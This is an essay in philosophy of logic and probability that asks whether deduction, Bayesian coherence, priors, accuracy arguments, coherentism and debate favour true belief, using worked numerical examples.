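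Defenders of large cardinal axioms can answer that the axioms' truth would explain why so much work with them has produced no contradiction. The same reasoning persuades people to believe in atoms, and it has some force. But a pluralist has another explanation, since consistent axioms are true in some universe of sets, which is all a pluralist claims for them. By Russell's middle condition, an axiom has only weak support while an equally plausible explanation exists on which it is false.

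There is even less evidence for or against CH. ZFC with CH and ZFC with its negation have the same theorems about the natural numbers, so no calculation could count against only one of them. The arguments on both sides concern how orderly, rich or natural the uncountable sets would be. Treating these qualities as signs of truth requires a further assumption about what sets are like, and that assumption also needs support.

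## Whether the rules of probability favour truth

An argument for an axiom usually falls short of proof, so people need a way to reason about how likely a claim is to be true. One way starts from credences, which are degrees of belief written as numbers from 0 to 1. Let H be the claim that Maria is at home. Someone certain of H has a credence of 1 in it, and someone who thinks H is as likely as not has a credence of 0.5.

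Credences are coherent if they obey the axioms of probability:

- No credence is below 0.
- Every logical truth has a credence of 1.
- If A and B can't both be true, the credence in "A or B" is the sum of the credences in A and in B.

One way to get coherent credences is to divide a total of 1 among the models. Suppose a friend gives 0.1 to model 1 (Maria is at home and in the office, because her office is in her house), 0.4 to model 2 (she is at home only), 0.3 to model 3 (in the office only) and 0.2 to model 4 (in neither place). The credence in a sentence is the total for the models in which it is true, so it is 0.5 for H ("Maria is at home"), 0.4 for O ("Maria is in the office") and 0.8 for "H or O". If the friend learns that Maria is not at home, only models 3 and 4 remain. Dividing their credences by 0.5 makes them add up to 1 again, and the credence in O rises from 0.4 to 0.6. Bayesians,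 who think people should change their credences in this way, call this updating.

Deduction is a special case of this scheme. If the premises all have a credence of 1, so does everything they entail. If they are less certain, the doubt about the conclusion (1 minus its credence) is at most the sum of the doubts about the premises. The friend's original doubts were 0.2 about "H or O" and 0.5 about "not H", so the doubt about O could be at most 0.7, and it was 0.6.

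### Ramsey's two logics

In his 1926 essay "Truth and Probability", Frank Ramsey divided logic into a logic of consistency and a logic of truth. He placed both formal deduction and the axioms of probability in the logic of consistency.

His reason had to do with betting. Suppose someone has a credence of 0.6 in H and 0.6 in "not H". They will pay 60p for a ticket worth £1 if H is true, and 60p for another worth £1 if "not H" is true. The two tickets cost £1.20 and exactly one pays out, so the buyer loses 20p wherever Maria is. Ramsey noted that people with incoherent credences can lose money like this, and that obeying the axioms prevents it. But someone with a credence of 0.99 in O and 0.01 in "not O" is safe from this trick even if Maria is on a train.

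In the logic of truth, Ramsey judged habits of thought by their results. If someone always expects yellow toadstools to be unwholesome, the best credence is the proportion of yellow toadstools that really are unwholesome, which has to be found by examining toadstools. Ramsey thought induction was a good habit because it generally leads to true opinions. He admitted that people know this only by induction, but saw no harm in that, since they also have to rely on memory to find out how accurate memory is.

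### Priors in place of axioms

A prior is the set of credences a reasoner holds before seeing the evidence. Carnap pointed out in *On Inductive Logic* (1945) that without a prior, the axioms of probability don't determine how strongly any evidence supports any hypothesis, except in special cases where the answer is 0 or 1. They only let people calculate further values once some are given, so Carnap called this part of the theory "quite useless for application" on its own. Deduction is similarly limited without non-logical axioms.

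An axiom behaves like a sentence with a prior credence of 1. Such a sentence is true in every model that has any credence, so removing some of those models can't lower its credence. Likewise, a credence of 0 stays at 0. Evidence can raise or lower credences between these extremes, and one might hope that with enough of this flexibility the choice of prior would hardly matter.

### Ten successes in ten trials

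Suppose a machine produces either a success or a failure at each trial, and nobody knows how it works. It has produced ten successes in ten trials. Three people who have watched it all have coherent credences but disagree about the next trial. Huemer, in *Explanationist Aid for the Theory of Inductive Logic*, calls their attitudes inductivism, scepticism and counter-inductivism.

The inductivist follows Laplace's rule, by which the credence in another success after s successes in n trials is (s + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes in ten trials, this is 11/12. The rule follows from a prior that treats every possible number of successes alike. Eleven trials can contain anything from 0 to 11 successes, so each number gets a credence of 1/12. Eleven successes can occur in only one order, so that sequence gets the full 1/12. Ten successes and one failure can occur in eleven orders, so the sequence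 in which only the last trial fails gets 1/11 of 1/12. After ten successes, another success is therefore eleven times as likely as a failure.

The sceptic starts with equal credence in every complete description. After ten successes, two of the 2,048 possible sequences of eleven results remain, one ending in success and one in failure. The sceptic's credence in another success is therefore 1/2, as it would be after ten failures. Carnap rejected this prior because using it would mean "never to let our past experiences influence our expectations for the future".

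The counter-inductivist swaps successes and failures in Laplace's rule, so their credence that the next trial will succeed is (f + 1)/(n + 2) after f failures in n trials. After ten successes and no failures, this is 1/12.

| Reasoner | Credence beforehand in ten successes | Credence now in another success |
|---|---|---|
| Inductivist | 1/11 | 11/12 |
| Sceptic | 1/1,024 | 1/2 |
| Counter-inductivist | 1/39,916,800 | 1/12 |

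All of these people satisfy the axioms of probability. Multiplying a person's credences for each result in turn gives their credence for the whole sequence, and their credences for the 2,048 possible sequences add up to 1. The same is true of any rule that gives a number from 0 to 1 for the next trial after every possible history. No bookmaker could devise a set of bets that one of these people would consider fair but be sure to lose money on.

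Each attitude also suits some situations. If a coin is known to be fair, the chance of heads is still 1/2 after fifty heads in a row. Huemer's example for counter-inductivism is Russian roulette without spinning the cylinder again, where each survival makes the next shot more dangerous. In *Where Recursive Justification Hits Bottom*, Yudkowsky gives a case in which the same evidence supports opposite predictions, depending on how the urn was set up. Someone has drawn three red balls and six white ones from an urn. If the urn-maker picked a fixed chance of red at random, the credence that the next ball is red should be 4/11. If the urn started with ten balls of each colour, it should be 7/11.

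The counter-inductivist's record counts against the reversed rule only for someone whose prior gave other rules some credence. Ten successes in a row were almost impossible according to the reversed rule, and someone who had started with a credence of 1/3 in each of the three rules would now have a credence of about 0.99 in Laplace's. The counter-inductivist gave the other rules no credence and so has nothing to switch to. Yudkowsky imagines asking beings of this kind why they keep using priors that never work, and they answer, "Because it's never worked for us before!"

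### Adding a symmetry condition

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic*, Carnap required credences to obey the axioms and also to treat individuals alike, so that only the number of successes matters, not which trials they occur in. The reversed rule fails this test because it gives the sequence success, success, failure a credence of 1/8, but success, failure, success a credence of 1/6.

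The condition doesn't exclude counter-inductivism altogether. Someone might be certain that the machine works like drawing without replacement from an urn containing eleven successes and eleven failures. This person treats all orders alike and, after ten successes, also has a credence of 1/12 in another success.

The condition is stronger if the trials can go on forever. The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved in the 1930s that anyone who treats all orders of an endless sequence alike has the same credences as someone tossing a coin whose bias they may not know. For such a person, a run of successes can raise the credence in another success or leave it unchanged, but never lower it.

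So coherence and symmetry together favour induction, but symmetry is an assumption about the subject matter. Suppose the machine alternates between success and failure. After ten trials, Laplace's rule gives another success a credence of 6/12, and the credence will stay close to 1/2 however long the pattern continues. Someone who thought that order might matter could have noticed the pattern.

### Treating possibilities equally

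Both the inductivist and the sceptic could claim to have started without favouritism. Each uses the principle of indifference, that two possibilities should have equal credence if there is no reason to prefer either. The inductivist applies it to the number of successes and the sceptic to whole sequences. Four trials have five possible numbers of successes and sixteen possible sequences, so the inductivist's credence in four successes is 1/5 and the sceptic's is 1/16.

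Huemer gives another example. Sue's 100-mile drive took between one and two hours. If all durations are equally likely, the chance that it took less than an hour and a half is 1/2. But her average speed was between 50 and 100 miles per hour, and if all speeds are equally likely, that same chance is 2/3. Carnap concluded that the principle of indifference leads to contradictions and that people must give up its general form.

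Huemer tries to save the principle of indifference by applying it to whatever is most basic in the order of explanation. If the machine has a fixed chance of success, that chance helps to explain the sequence of results, not the other way round. Treating all possible chances as equally likely then leads to Laplace's rule. This is a reasonable way to choose between the two priors for a machine that has a fixed chance, but it doesn't help someone who wonders whether the machine has one.

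The philosopher John Norton argues that people should use probabilities only where background facts support them. One of his examples is Laplace's use of the rule for sunrises. Laplace took the Sun to have risen every day for 5,000 years, or 1,826,213 days, which makes the odds of another sunrise 1,826,214 to 1. He immediately added that someone who understood what governs the days and seasons should be far more confident.

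With a bad prior, even excellent evidence can lead to a false conclusion. The blog post *Truth-conduciveness and rational priors* points out that, with some priors, everything people have read and heard strongly indicates that John McCain won the 2008 US presidential election. Someone with such a prior might believe, for instance, that news reports tend to say the opposite of what happened. Rational priors should presumably favour reliable senses, simple theories and a future that resembles the past, but the post raises the question of where this list comes from. Yudkowsky answers that natural selection would have quickly eliminated creatures whose priors always failed. That may well explain why human priors are fairly good, but it is a biological explanation, and anyone who accepts it is already using induction.

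*What is an anti-Occamian prior*, a post on the rationalist forum LessWrong, tries to derive a preference for simplicity from the axioms of probability alone. Suppose there are infinitely many rival hypotheses, but only finitely many of each length. If one of them has a credence of 0.01%, at most 9,999 others can be at least as likely, since the total can't exceed 100%. So beyond some length, every hypothesis is less likely than this one.

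The argument is correct, but it puts no limit on that length. A prior could favour longer hypotheses up to a million pages and still be consistent with it. The same reasoning applies to any other way of listing the hypotheses. If we listed the strangest first, it would show that any given strange hypothesis with a positive credence is more likely than all but finitely many of the less strange ones.

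### No free lunch

A well-known theorem in computer science resembles the sceptic's position. It concerns programs that learn from labelled examples, such as photographs marked "swan" or "not swan", and then label new ones. Wolpert (1996), in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*, showed that all such programs mislabel unseen examples equally often on average, if one gives equal weight to every possible way of assigning the labels.

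This includes methods that seem absurd. In cross-validation, a programmer sets aside some of the examples, tests several methods on them and chooses the most accurate. In "anti-cross-validation", the programmer runs the same tests but chooses the least accurate. On Wolpert's average, the two do equally well on new cases.

For the machine's eleven trials, the proof starts by pairing each of the 2,048 possible sequences with the one that differs from it only in the last result. Any method that predicts the last result from the first ten makes the same prediction for both sequences in a pair, so it is right about exactly one of them. Predicting the more common result so far is therefore right for half the sequences, and so is predicting the less common one.

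The website *No Free Lunch Theorems* connects the theorem with David Hume, the eighteenth-century philosopher who argued that past experience gives us no reason to draw conclusions about anything we haven't experienced. However, an average over all worlds has to give them weights, and equal weights are the sceptic's prior, under which the past contains no information about the future. Unsurprisingly, learning is useless under that prior. Wolpert himself does not recommend equal weights as a description of the world.

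If one instead gives equal weight to each possible number of successes, as Laplace did, the methods no longer do equally well. After ten trials, predicting the more common result has an 8/11 chance of being right, or about 73%, and predicting the less common one has a 3/11 chance. Both methods guess at random after five successes and five failures. Neither set of weights is more neutral than the other.

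Part of the result holds without averaging. If two methods ever make different predictions from the same data, each prediction is correct in some possible world. So no method is at least as good as every other in all possible worlds.

In *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning*, Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2022) object to the idea that a learning method should work from data alone. They argue that many standard methods also need the user to supply a set of candidate rules, which amounts to an assumption about the subject. One can then justify the method relative to that assumption.

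For example, suppose a user supplies a hundred candidate rules for recognising swans, and the method picks whichever makes the fewest mistakes on 2,000 examples. If the examples and the new cases come independently from the same source, there is less than a 1% chance that even one rule's error rate on the examples differs from its true error rate by more than 5 percentage points. The method will therefore almost certainly pick a rule whose true error rate is within 10 points of the best rule's. But if all hundred rules are terrible, it will pick a terrible rule. What the method guarantees, like what a valid argument guarantees, depends on what the user puts in.

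### The accuracy argument

De Finetti and, later, the philosopher James Joyce found a connection between coherence and truth that doesn't depend on bets or on assumptions about the world. Joyce's *A Nonpragmatic Vindication of Probabilism* (1998) starts from the complaint that losing money is a practical problem and doesn't show anything wrong with incoherent credences as beliefs.

The argument starts from the premise that a credence is better the closer it is to the truth. Pettigrew (2015) describes a strong form of this premise, on which accuracy alone makes one credence better than another as a belief. A credence is more accurate the higher it is if the sentence is true, and the lower it is if the sentence is false. One way to measure inaccuracy is squared error, which adds up the squared distance of each credence from 1 if its sentence is true, or from 0 if it is false.

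Whether A is true or false, someone with a credence of 0.6 in A and 0.6 in "not A" has a squared error of 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52, while someone with a credence of 0.5 in each has a squared error of 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.50. So the coherent pair is closer to the truth than the incoherent one in both cases.

One can see why by drawing a square, with the credence in A measured along one side and the credence in "not A" along the other. The corner (1, 0) represents the truth if A is true, and (0, 1) represents it if A is false. Coherent pairs lie on the line between these corners, and squared error is the squared distance from the corner that matches the facts. The pair (0.6, 0.6) is off the line, and the nearest point on it is (0.5, 0.5). By Pythagoras's theorem, moving straight to the line reduces the squared distance from both corners by the same amount, here 0.02.

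De Finetti proved the general result for squared error and any finite number of sentences. It has two parts:

- For any incoherent credences, there are coherent ones that are more accurate in every model.
- For any coherent credences, no others are at least as accurate in every model.

The theorem is the best reason to think that the rules of probability are not neutral about truth, because it implies that an incoherent person could get closer to the truth without learning anything about the world. But it does not show that coherent people are close to the truth, or even closer than a particular incoherent person.

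| Credences in A and "not A" | Coherent? | Squared error if A is true | Squared error if A is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 0.6 | no | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | yes | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.4 and 0.6 | yes | 0.72 | 0.32 |
| 0.1 and 0.9 | yes | 1.62 | 0.02 |

If A is true, the coherent pair 0.1 and 0.9 has more than three times the error of the incoherent pair 0.6 and 0.6. A coherent pair has a smaller error than the incoherent one whether A is true or false only if its credence in A is between about 0.49 and 0.51. Someone who became coherent by lowering their credence in A to 0.4 would have a larger error if A were true. Coherence also doesn't guarantee that evidence will bring credences closer to the truth, since the counter-inductivist was coherent throughout.

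The argument assumes that credences should be close to the truth. If someone instead wanted high credences in falsehoods and low ones in truths, the same geometry would apply, but the best credences would be 1 minus the coherent ones. This person would have a credence of 0 in every logical truth and 1 in every contradiction. The axioms of probability suit people who want truth, as the forward rules of deduction do.

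The result also depends on the measure of error. One could add up the distances without squaring them. Suppose that exactly one of three people broke a window. Someone with a credence of 0 in each person's guilt is incoherent, but the distances add up to 1 whoever did it. For a coherent person with a credence of 1/3 in each, they add up to 2/3 + 1/3 + 1/3, or 4/3. On this measure the incoherent credences are more accurate in every case. With squared error, the totals are 1 and 2/3, so the coherent credences are more accurate.

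Joyce listed conditions for a good measure that exclude simple distance. Maher replied in *Joyce's Argument for Probabilism* that Joyce's argument for one of these conditions is invalid, his argument for another has a false premise, and the conclusion doesn't follow without these two conditions.

Most philosophers who use such arguments now assume a "strictly proper" measure, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms*. On these measures, anyone with coherent credences expects those credences to be more accurate than any others. Squared error is strictly proper, but simple distance isn't. A person with a credence of 0.6 in A expects an average distance from the truth of 0.48 if they keep that credence, but only 0.40 if they become certain of A. It would be strange if becoming certain without new evidence improved expected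 accuracy, so there is a good case against simple distance. However, someone who saw nothing special about coherent credences might not agree that people who have them must expect them to be the most accurate.

### Agreement in the long run

Bayesians also argue, in answer to worries about priors, that enough evidence makes the priors unimportant. Suppose two people toss a bent coin. One uses Laplace's rule, and the other starts as if they had already seen nineteen heads and one tail. Their initial credences in heads are 0.5 and 0.91. After 1,000 tosses with 700 heads, their credences are 0.700 and 0.705.

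Haim Gaifman and Marc Snir published a very general theorem of this kind in 1982. Suppose that any two possible worlds differ in something that people will eventually observe. Then, for any sentence of the language, a Bayesian has a credence of 1 that their own credence in it will approach 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false. Bayesians who rule out the same things at the start can also expect to end up agreeing.

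*Pride and Probability* stresses that the theorem is about what Bayesians should expect given their own credences. The sceptic who treats all sequences alike has a credence of 1 that the proportion of successes will approach 1/2. If the machine really succeeds 70% of the time, the sceptic will keep predicting 1/2 and remain certain that the proportion will eventually approach it. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the sceptic's prior gave a total credence of 0 to the sequences in which the proportion approaches 70%. That prior also gives a credence of 0 to every single endless sequence, including the one that actually occurs.

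Belot (2013), in *Bayesian Orgulity*, argues that the theorems are an embarrassment for Bayesians because they make a kind of arrogance compulsory. He calls a person open-minded about a hypothesis, such as that successes will eventually stop for good, if, whatever the results so far, some further results would push their credence in it above 1/2 and others would push it below. An opponent who knew this person's prior could choose results that pushed the credence up and down forever, so that it never settled. Yet the person must be certain beforehand that this won't happen.

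Belot shows that failure is "typical" for an open-minded person, in a topological sense that can be explained with a game. Two players take turns adding any finite number of results to a sequence. A set of sequences is typical if the second player can always make the finished sequence belong to it. On every turn, this player can push an open-minded person's credence up and down, so the sequences on which the credence never settles are typical.

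Sequences that are typical in this sense can be unlikely. On every turn, the same player can add enough successes to bring the proportion of successes above 90%, and then enough failures to bring it below 10%. So sequences in which the proportion never settles are typical too, although with a fair coin it settles with probability 1. Belot's result therefore doesn't show that open-minded people usually fail, but it does show that their certainty of success comes from their priors, since another reasonable way of measuring sets of sequences gives the opposite answer.

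Elga points out in *Bayesian Humility* that the charge of arrogance depends on countable additivity, which extends the axiom about sums to infinitely many alternatives. Some Bayesians accept only the finite version, so they can doubt that their credences will converge to the truth. Even with countable additivity, the theorems don't establish how long convergence will take. For any number of trials, two open-minded people could have priors so different that they would still disagree afterwards.

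### Beliefs that support one another

Philosophers also call a set of beliefs coherent when they fit together and support one another, which is different from having coherent credences. Coherentists hold that this kind of fit is what justifies a belief. Most of them don't think it also makes the belief true, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification*. But one would hope that beliefs that fit together better are at least more likely to be true.

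In 1994 Peter Klein and Ted Warfield argued that a more coherent set of beliefs need not be more likely to be true. In their example, a detective believes that several witnesses saw a Mr Dunnit commit a murder, and that another good witness saw him far away at the time. These beliefs fit together badly until the detective comes to believe that Dunnit has an identical twin, which explains the conflicting sightings. The new set is more coherent, but it includes an additional claim, and adding a claim can never make it more likely that all the claims are true.

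Critics thought this comparison unfair because a larger set has more ways to be wrong, and the comparison ignores the evidence that led the detective to the new belief. It seems better to compare sets of the same size and ask how likely they are, given that witnesses have reported them. Agreement between witnesses can be good evidence. Suppose there are ten equally likely suspects, and each witness independently names the culprit with a probability of 0.3 and otherwise names one of the other nine at random. If one witness accuses Dunnit, the probability that he did it is 30%. If two do, it is 62%, and if three do, 86%.

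These figures depend on how the witnesses choose whom to name. If they are guessing, each has a 10% chance of being right, and the probability that Dunnit is guilty stays at 10% however many agree. If the others copied the first witness, it stays at 30%. If they are protecting the culprit, so that each names him only 5% of the time, two accusations against Dunnit make him less likely to be guilty than one does.

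Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann in 2003, and Erik Olsson in 2005, published proofs that no measure of coherence can guarantee that a more coherent set of reports is more likely to be true, even when the witnesses are independent and fairly reliable and other things are equal. Two sets of three reports illustrate the difficulty. Before anyone speaks, each set has a 10% chance of being entirely true. In set S, there is a 90% chance that exactly two reports are false. In set T, there is a 20% chance that exactly one is false and a 70% chance that all three are.

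| How much more readily witnesses report truths than falsehoods | Chance that all of S is true | Chance that all of T is true |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 92% | 83% |
| 2 times | 31% | 35% |

S is more likely to be true than T if the witnesses are very reliable, but less likely if they are less reliable. A measure based only on how the reports fit together has to give the same ranking in both cases. Unless the sets tie, it will rank the less likely one higher in one of the cases. A coherentist could let the measure depend on the witnesses' reliability, but would then have to know how reliable they are before coherence indicates anything about truth.

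### The preface paradox

In 1965 the logician David Makinson described a case that raises the question of whether conflicting beliefs can be reasonable. An author has checked every statement in a new book and believes each of them. The author also knows how often careful authors make mistakes, and so writes in the preface that the book probably contains some errors.

Suppose an author has a credence of 0.99 in each of 500 statements. If mistakes in different statements are independent, the credence that all 500 are true is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.007. The author should then have a credence of about 0.993 that at least one is false, which is higher than the credence in any single statement. These credences are coherent. But if believing something means having a credence of at least 0.99 in it, the author has 501 beliefs that can't all be true.

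To become consistent, the author could stop believing that any of the 500 statements are mistaken, which would be unreasonable. Dropping one statement would not be enough, because the other 499 would probably still contain errors. Dropping all 500 would mean giving up about 495 truths to avoid about five falsehoods. Keeping the inconsistent beliefs seems better than any of these options. This is awkward for coherentists who think justified beliefs must be consistent. In *Coherentism and Justified Inconsistent Beliefs*, Kvanvig considers it the most pressing difficulty they face.

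Carnap's approach avoids the inconsistency by describing opinions only in degrees, not as beliefs that people either accept or reject. But people do assert things, and the author has to decide which sentences to print. Another response lets the author believe each statement without believing all of them joined by "and". Jaśkowski's logic for discussions also blocks the step of joining separate statements with "and", but for a different reason.

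If the author does not join the statements, no single belief is contradictory, so explosion does not arise. But if a reader found that a statement on page 40 contradicted one on page 212, the author would know that at least one of the two was false and could no longer have a credence of 0.99 in both.

Deduction from many premises can be risky even when each premise is nearly certain. If the doubt about each of three premises is 0.01, the doubt about what they entail can be at most 0.03. With 500 premises the limit is 5, which excludes nothing because doubt cannot exceed 1. An author can therefore be nearly certain of each of the 500 statements in a book, yet almost sure that "Every statement in this book is true" is false, even though it follows validly from them.

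## Whether logical argument gives an advantage to the side that is right

The author in the preface paradox may never find the book's errors alone, but a critical reader might. Logic could therefore favour truth by helping people who are right win arguments against people who are wrong, an effect that doesn't show up when one studies a single reasoner.

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, argues in *Guided By The Beauty Of Our Weapons* that logical debate is an asymmetric weapon. It favors the side that is right, because that side will have stronger evidence and better arguments. He calls violence a symmetric weapon, because it works as well for bad people as for good ones. Rhetoric is symmetric too, since both Martin Luther King and Hitler used it successfully. So are documentaries. A health agency can film a smoker who got lung cancer, and a tobacco company can film someone whose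 cancer came from asbestos. If both hire good film-makers, Alexander expects both films to convince people, whatever the facts are. With symmetric weapons, the side that is right should win about half the time.

He claims this only for ideal conditions, in which everyone is charitable, intelligent and wise, and he adds that such conditions may never occur. He also lists five minimum standards for a productive debate:

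- Two people with opposing views talk to each other and listen.
- Both have chosen to take part because they hope to gain something from it.
- They respect each other, and each accepts that they might have false beliefs.
- No audience is cheering them on to score points.
- They agree on what the question is and stick to it.

Alexander thinks most political arguments fall short of these standards, so their failure to change minds is weak evidence against logical debate. Even a debate that meets the standards works slowly. He compares it to psychotherapy, in which patients who are sure that everyone hates them may need months of reviewing the evidence before they start to doubt that belief.

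### "Can only prove things that are true"

Alexander explains the asymmetry by saying that logic, done right, can only prove truths. If "done right" means only that each step is valid, the claim is false, because Maria's system proves that she is in the office while she is on a train. If it also means that the premises are true, the claim is correct, but then people need to know which premises are true before they can argue properly.

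On the second reading, there is still an asymmetry between the two sides. If Maria is on a train, every valid argument that she is in the office has at least one false premise, while a valid argument that she isn't there can have premises that are all true. An audience that recognised every false premise could therefore reject every valid argument for the wrong side without rejecting any good argument for the right side.

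Real audiences make mistakes. Suppose an audience has a 90% chance of accepting each true premise, judges each premise independently, and hears only valid arguments. The argument for the false conclusion has exactly one false premise. The table gives the chance that the audience accepts every premise of each argument.

| Situation | Argument for the truth | Argument for the falsehood |
|---|---|---|
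| Three premises each; false premise has a 60% chance | 73% | 49% |
| Three premises each; false premise has a 90% chance | 73% | 73% |
| Three premises each; false premise is a popular belief with a 95% chance | 73% | 77% |
| Six premises for the truth, two for the falsehood; false premise has a 60% chance | 53% | 54% |

The right side has an advantage in the first row because the audience is fairly good at telling true premises from false ones. The audience in the last row is just as good at this, but the truth takes longer to explain.

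Alexander accepts that people's ability to recognise truth is weak. He compares a mind to a delicate instrument in a hurricane, and hopes that many trustworthy people can average their readings. In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet published the mathematics of a similar idea. Pooling judgements strengthens whatever tendency people already have, towards truth or error. If 1,001 people vote independently and each has a 51% chance of being right, the majority is right about 74% of the time, and at 55% it is almost always right. But if each has a 49% chance, the majority is right only about 26% of the time.

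### When debate favours error

Ravid's *Asymmetric Weapons* summarises Davis Kingsley's reply to Alexander, in which Kingsley warned that a method can also favour the side that is wrong. For example, long meetings favour people with free time, and a rule against showing emotion favours people who stay calm easily, but neither group is especially likely to be right. People also have a reason to promote rules that help them win, and may do so without noticing.

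Alexander had second thoughts in 2019. Slate Star Codex's *Asymmetric Weapons Gone Bad* suggests that more debate can sometimes lead people further from the truth, even if unlimited debate would eventually lead them to it. His example is his own view of the minimum wage. At fifteen he thought minimum wages obviously helped the poor, and at twenty, after some basic economics, that they obviously destroyed jobs. At twenty-five he had read studies that found no job losses. By thirty he knew that a meta-analysis of 64 studies had found no harm and a review of more than 100 had found serious harm, and he was hopelessly confused. If the easy arguments on a question favour one answer and the harder ones favour another, a conscientious person may change sides several times.

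Another of Alexander's examples is the pay of American politicians. He thinks raising it to $1 million a year would cost each taxpayer about $2 and repay this many times over if it attracted slightly better people. But on television an opponent can ask why he wants to make millionaires richer while single mothers starve. This is the last row of the table, where a short bad argument does slightly better than a long good one.

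Losing an argument can also mislead the loser. Alexander's parents used to ask why he avoided phone calls. He had no answer, so he made the calls and hated them. Likewise, a psychiatrist can easily get autistic patients to admit that they can't justify their repetitive movements, though the movements may help them feel better. These arguments depend on the unstated premise that someone who can't give a good reason for doing something doesn't have one. That premise is false, so their conclusions are unreliable even if every step is valid.

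Alexander's largest example is socialism in Britain around 1900. He believes that educated people were more likely to favour it, while many of its opponents could appeal only to king, country and God, and that the opponents turned out to be right. This is a single case chosen with hindsight, and he invites readers who disagree about communism to think of another. Still, it shows how a side could be right before anyone had worked out good arguments for it. He therefore suggests leaving unpopular ideas alone for a while, as astronomers did with the theory that the Earth goes round the Sun when it still explained less than its rival. He doesn't conclude that people should reason less.

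### Accepting the conclusion or rejecting a premise

Even a valid argument from premises that someone believes need not persuade them. *Logic and Reasoning* (Harman, 1984) explains this by separating argument from reasoning. An argument connects premises to a conclusion, while reasoning is changing one's beliefs, which includes dropping old ones as well as adding new ones. Modus ponens has no exceptions as a rule about what follows from what, but people who believe "A" and "if A then B" shouldn't always come to believe B. If B is absurd, they may do better to give up one of those two beliefs.

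Suppose two colleagues hear this argument: everyone on today's rota is in the office, and Maria is on today's rota, so Maria is in the office. Both have a credence of 0.9 in each premise. One has no idea where Maria is and has a credence of 0.5 in the conclusion. The other saw her board a train and has a credence of 0.01. Both treat the three claims as independent until they notice that the premises entail the conclusion. They then update by ruling out the combination of true premises and a false conclusion.

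| Colleague | Conclusion, before | Conclusion, after | Each premise, before | Each premise, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has no idea where Maria is | 0.50 | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.83 |
| Saw Maria board a train | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.50 |

The argument convinces the first colleague and makes the second doubt the rota. Both have responded reasonably to the same piece of logic.

Philosophers have a saying for this: "One man's modus ponens is another man's modus tollens." (Modus tollens is the rule for inferring "not A" from "if A then B" and "not B".) Gwern Branwen's *One Man's Modus Ponens* collects many examples. The best known is G. E. Moore's answer to philosophers who argued that nobody can know there is an external world. Moore was more certain that he had a hand than he was of any premise in their arguments, so he concluded that one of the premises was false.

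Two parallel passages by the mathematician Timothy Gowers show how hard it can be to decide whether to reject an assumption or accept its strange consequence. The first starts from the assumption that every polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients has a solution that is a fraction. Applied to x² = 2, this leads to a whole number that is both even and odd. The second starts from the assumption that every polynomial equation has a solution of some kind. Applied to x² = −1, this leads to a number that is not positive, negative or zero. Each passage ends with the conclusion that its strange new numbers deserve further study. Mathematicians reject the assumption in the first case, but in the second they accept the new number and call it i. One good reason is that they can construct the complex numbers from pairs of real numbers, so i leads to a contradiction only if the real numbers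 do. Nobody can do this for a whole number that is both even and odd.

Reversing an argument does not show where it went wrong. Gwern quotes Gary Drescher's distinction between countering an argument, by arguing for the opposite conclusion, and invalidating it, by finding the false premise or bad step. Moore countered the sceptics, but someone still had to work out which premise was wrong. Reversal can also become an excuse for fanaticism, because anyone with a credence of 0 in a conclusion will reject a premise of every valid argument for it. Thomas Nagel describes Alvin Plantinga's view that Christians who believe in the resurrection by faith need not abandon that belief because of general biological evidence. Plantinga compares them to a defendant who remembers not committing a crime, despite strong evidence of guilt. The comparison works only if faith is as reliable as memory, which an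 atheist would deny.

Harman gives two more reasons why people shouldn't simply believe whatever follows from their beliefs. One is that doing so would clutter their memory. "I am wearing blue socks" entails "I am wearing blue socks or pigs can fly" and endless other sentences that aren't worth remembering. The other is that people who discover a contradiction in their beliefs may have no time to find its source. They can sensibly keep the beliefs for now and avoid drawing conclusions from the contradiction.

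Perhaps people should at least believe the obvious consequences of what they believe. In *Change in View* (1986), Harman objected that any proof can be broken into obvious steps, so this rule would again require people to believe everything that follows from their beliefs. Richard Feldman (1989), reviewing the book, found a gap in this objection. Suppose P obviously entails Q, and Q obviously entails R, but it isn't obvious that P entails R. Someone who believes P ought to believe Q, but until they do, the rule doesn't require them to believe R.

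### Where the "ought" comes from

Gillian Russell goes further than Harman, arguing that logic contains no rules for belief at all. In Russell's part of *Logical pluralism without the normativity* (Blake-Turner and Russell, 2018), Russell points out that theories of logic are about sentences, models and truth, and don't mention belief or what anyone ought to do. Physics is similar. Given Newton's law that force equals mass times acceleration, someone who believes the force is 24 newtons shouldn't believe that mass times acceleration is anything else. This "shouldn't" comes from combining the law with a separate norm, that people should believe only truths. Russell thinks the same norm explains why logic matters to belief. MacFarlane, in *Is Logic a Normative Discipline?*, finds a similar idea in Frege, for whom the basic instruction was to judge only what is true.

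Some philosophers have tried to connect logic to belief with "bridge principles", such as "if A entails B, you ought not to believe A while disbelieving B". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Normative Status of Logic* describes eighteen basic kinds. They differ in whether the principle gives an obligation, a permission or a reason, whether it concerns believing a conclusion or not disbelieving it, and which part of the principle the obligation covers. Many need further limits. For example, the axioms of arithmetic may entail an interesting theorem whose shortest proof has more steps than there are protons in the visible universe, and nobody can be obliged to believe the theorem on that basis.

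Russell's general reply to bridge principles is that if a principle follows from facts about entailment alone, it can't contain an "ought", because those facts don't. If it depends on anything else, the "ought" comes from outside logic. Farley and Gould, in *A Rossian Account of the Normativity of Logic*, accept this point about bridge principles but don't think Russell has shown that logic is purely descriptive. They treat logical rules like W. D. Ross's moral duties, such as the duty to keep a promise, which always count for something but can give way to more important duties. Suppose you believe that if Jane is home, her porch light is on, and you see that the light is off. On their account, once you notice that this entails that she is out, you have to believe she is out, reject a premise, or point to an overriding reason for doing neither.

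That seems right about how people should respond, but Russell can agree. Someone who wants true beliefs has reason not to ignore the conflict, because "if Jane is home, the light is on", "the light is off" and "Jane is home" can't all be true. So the example doesn't settle whether the obligation to respond is part of logic. If Russell is right, logic helps people believe truths because they already want to.

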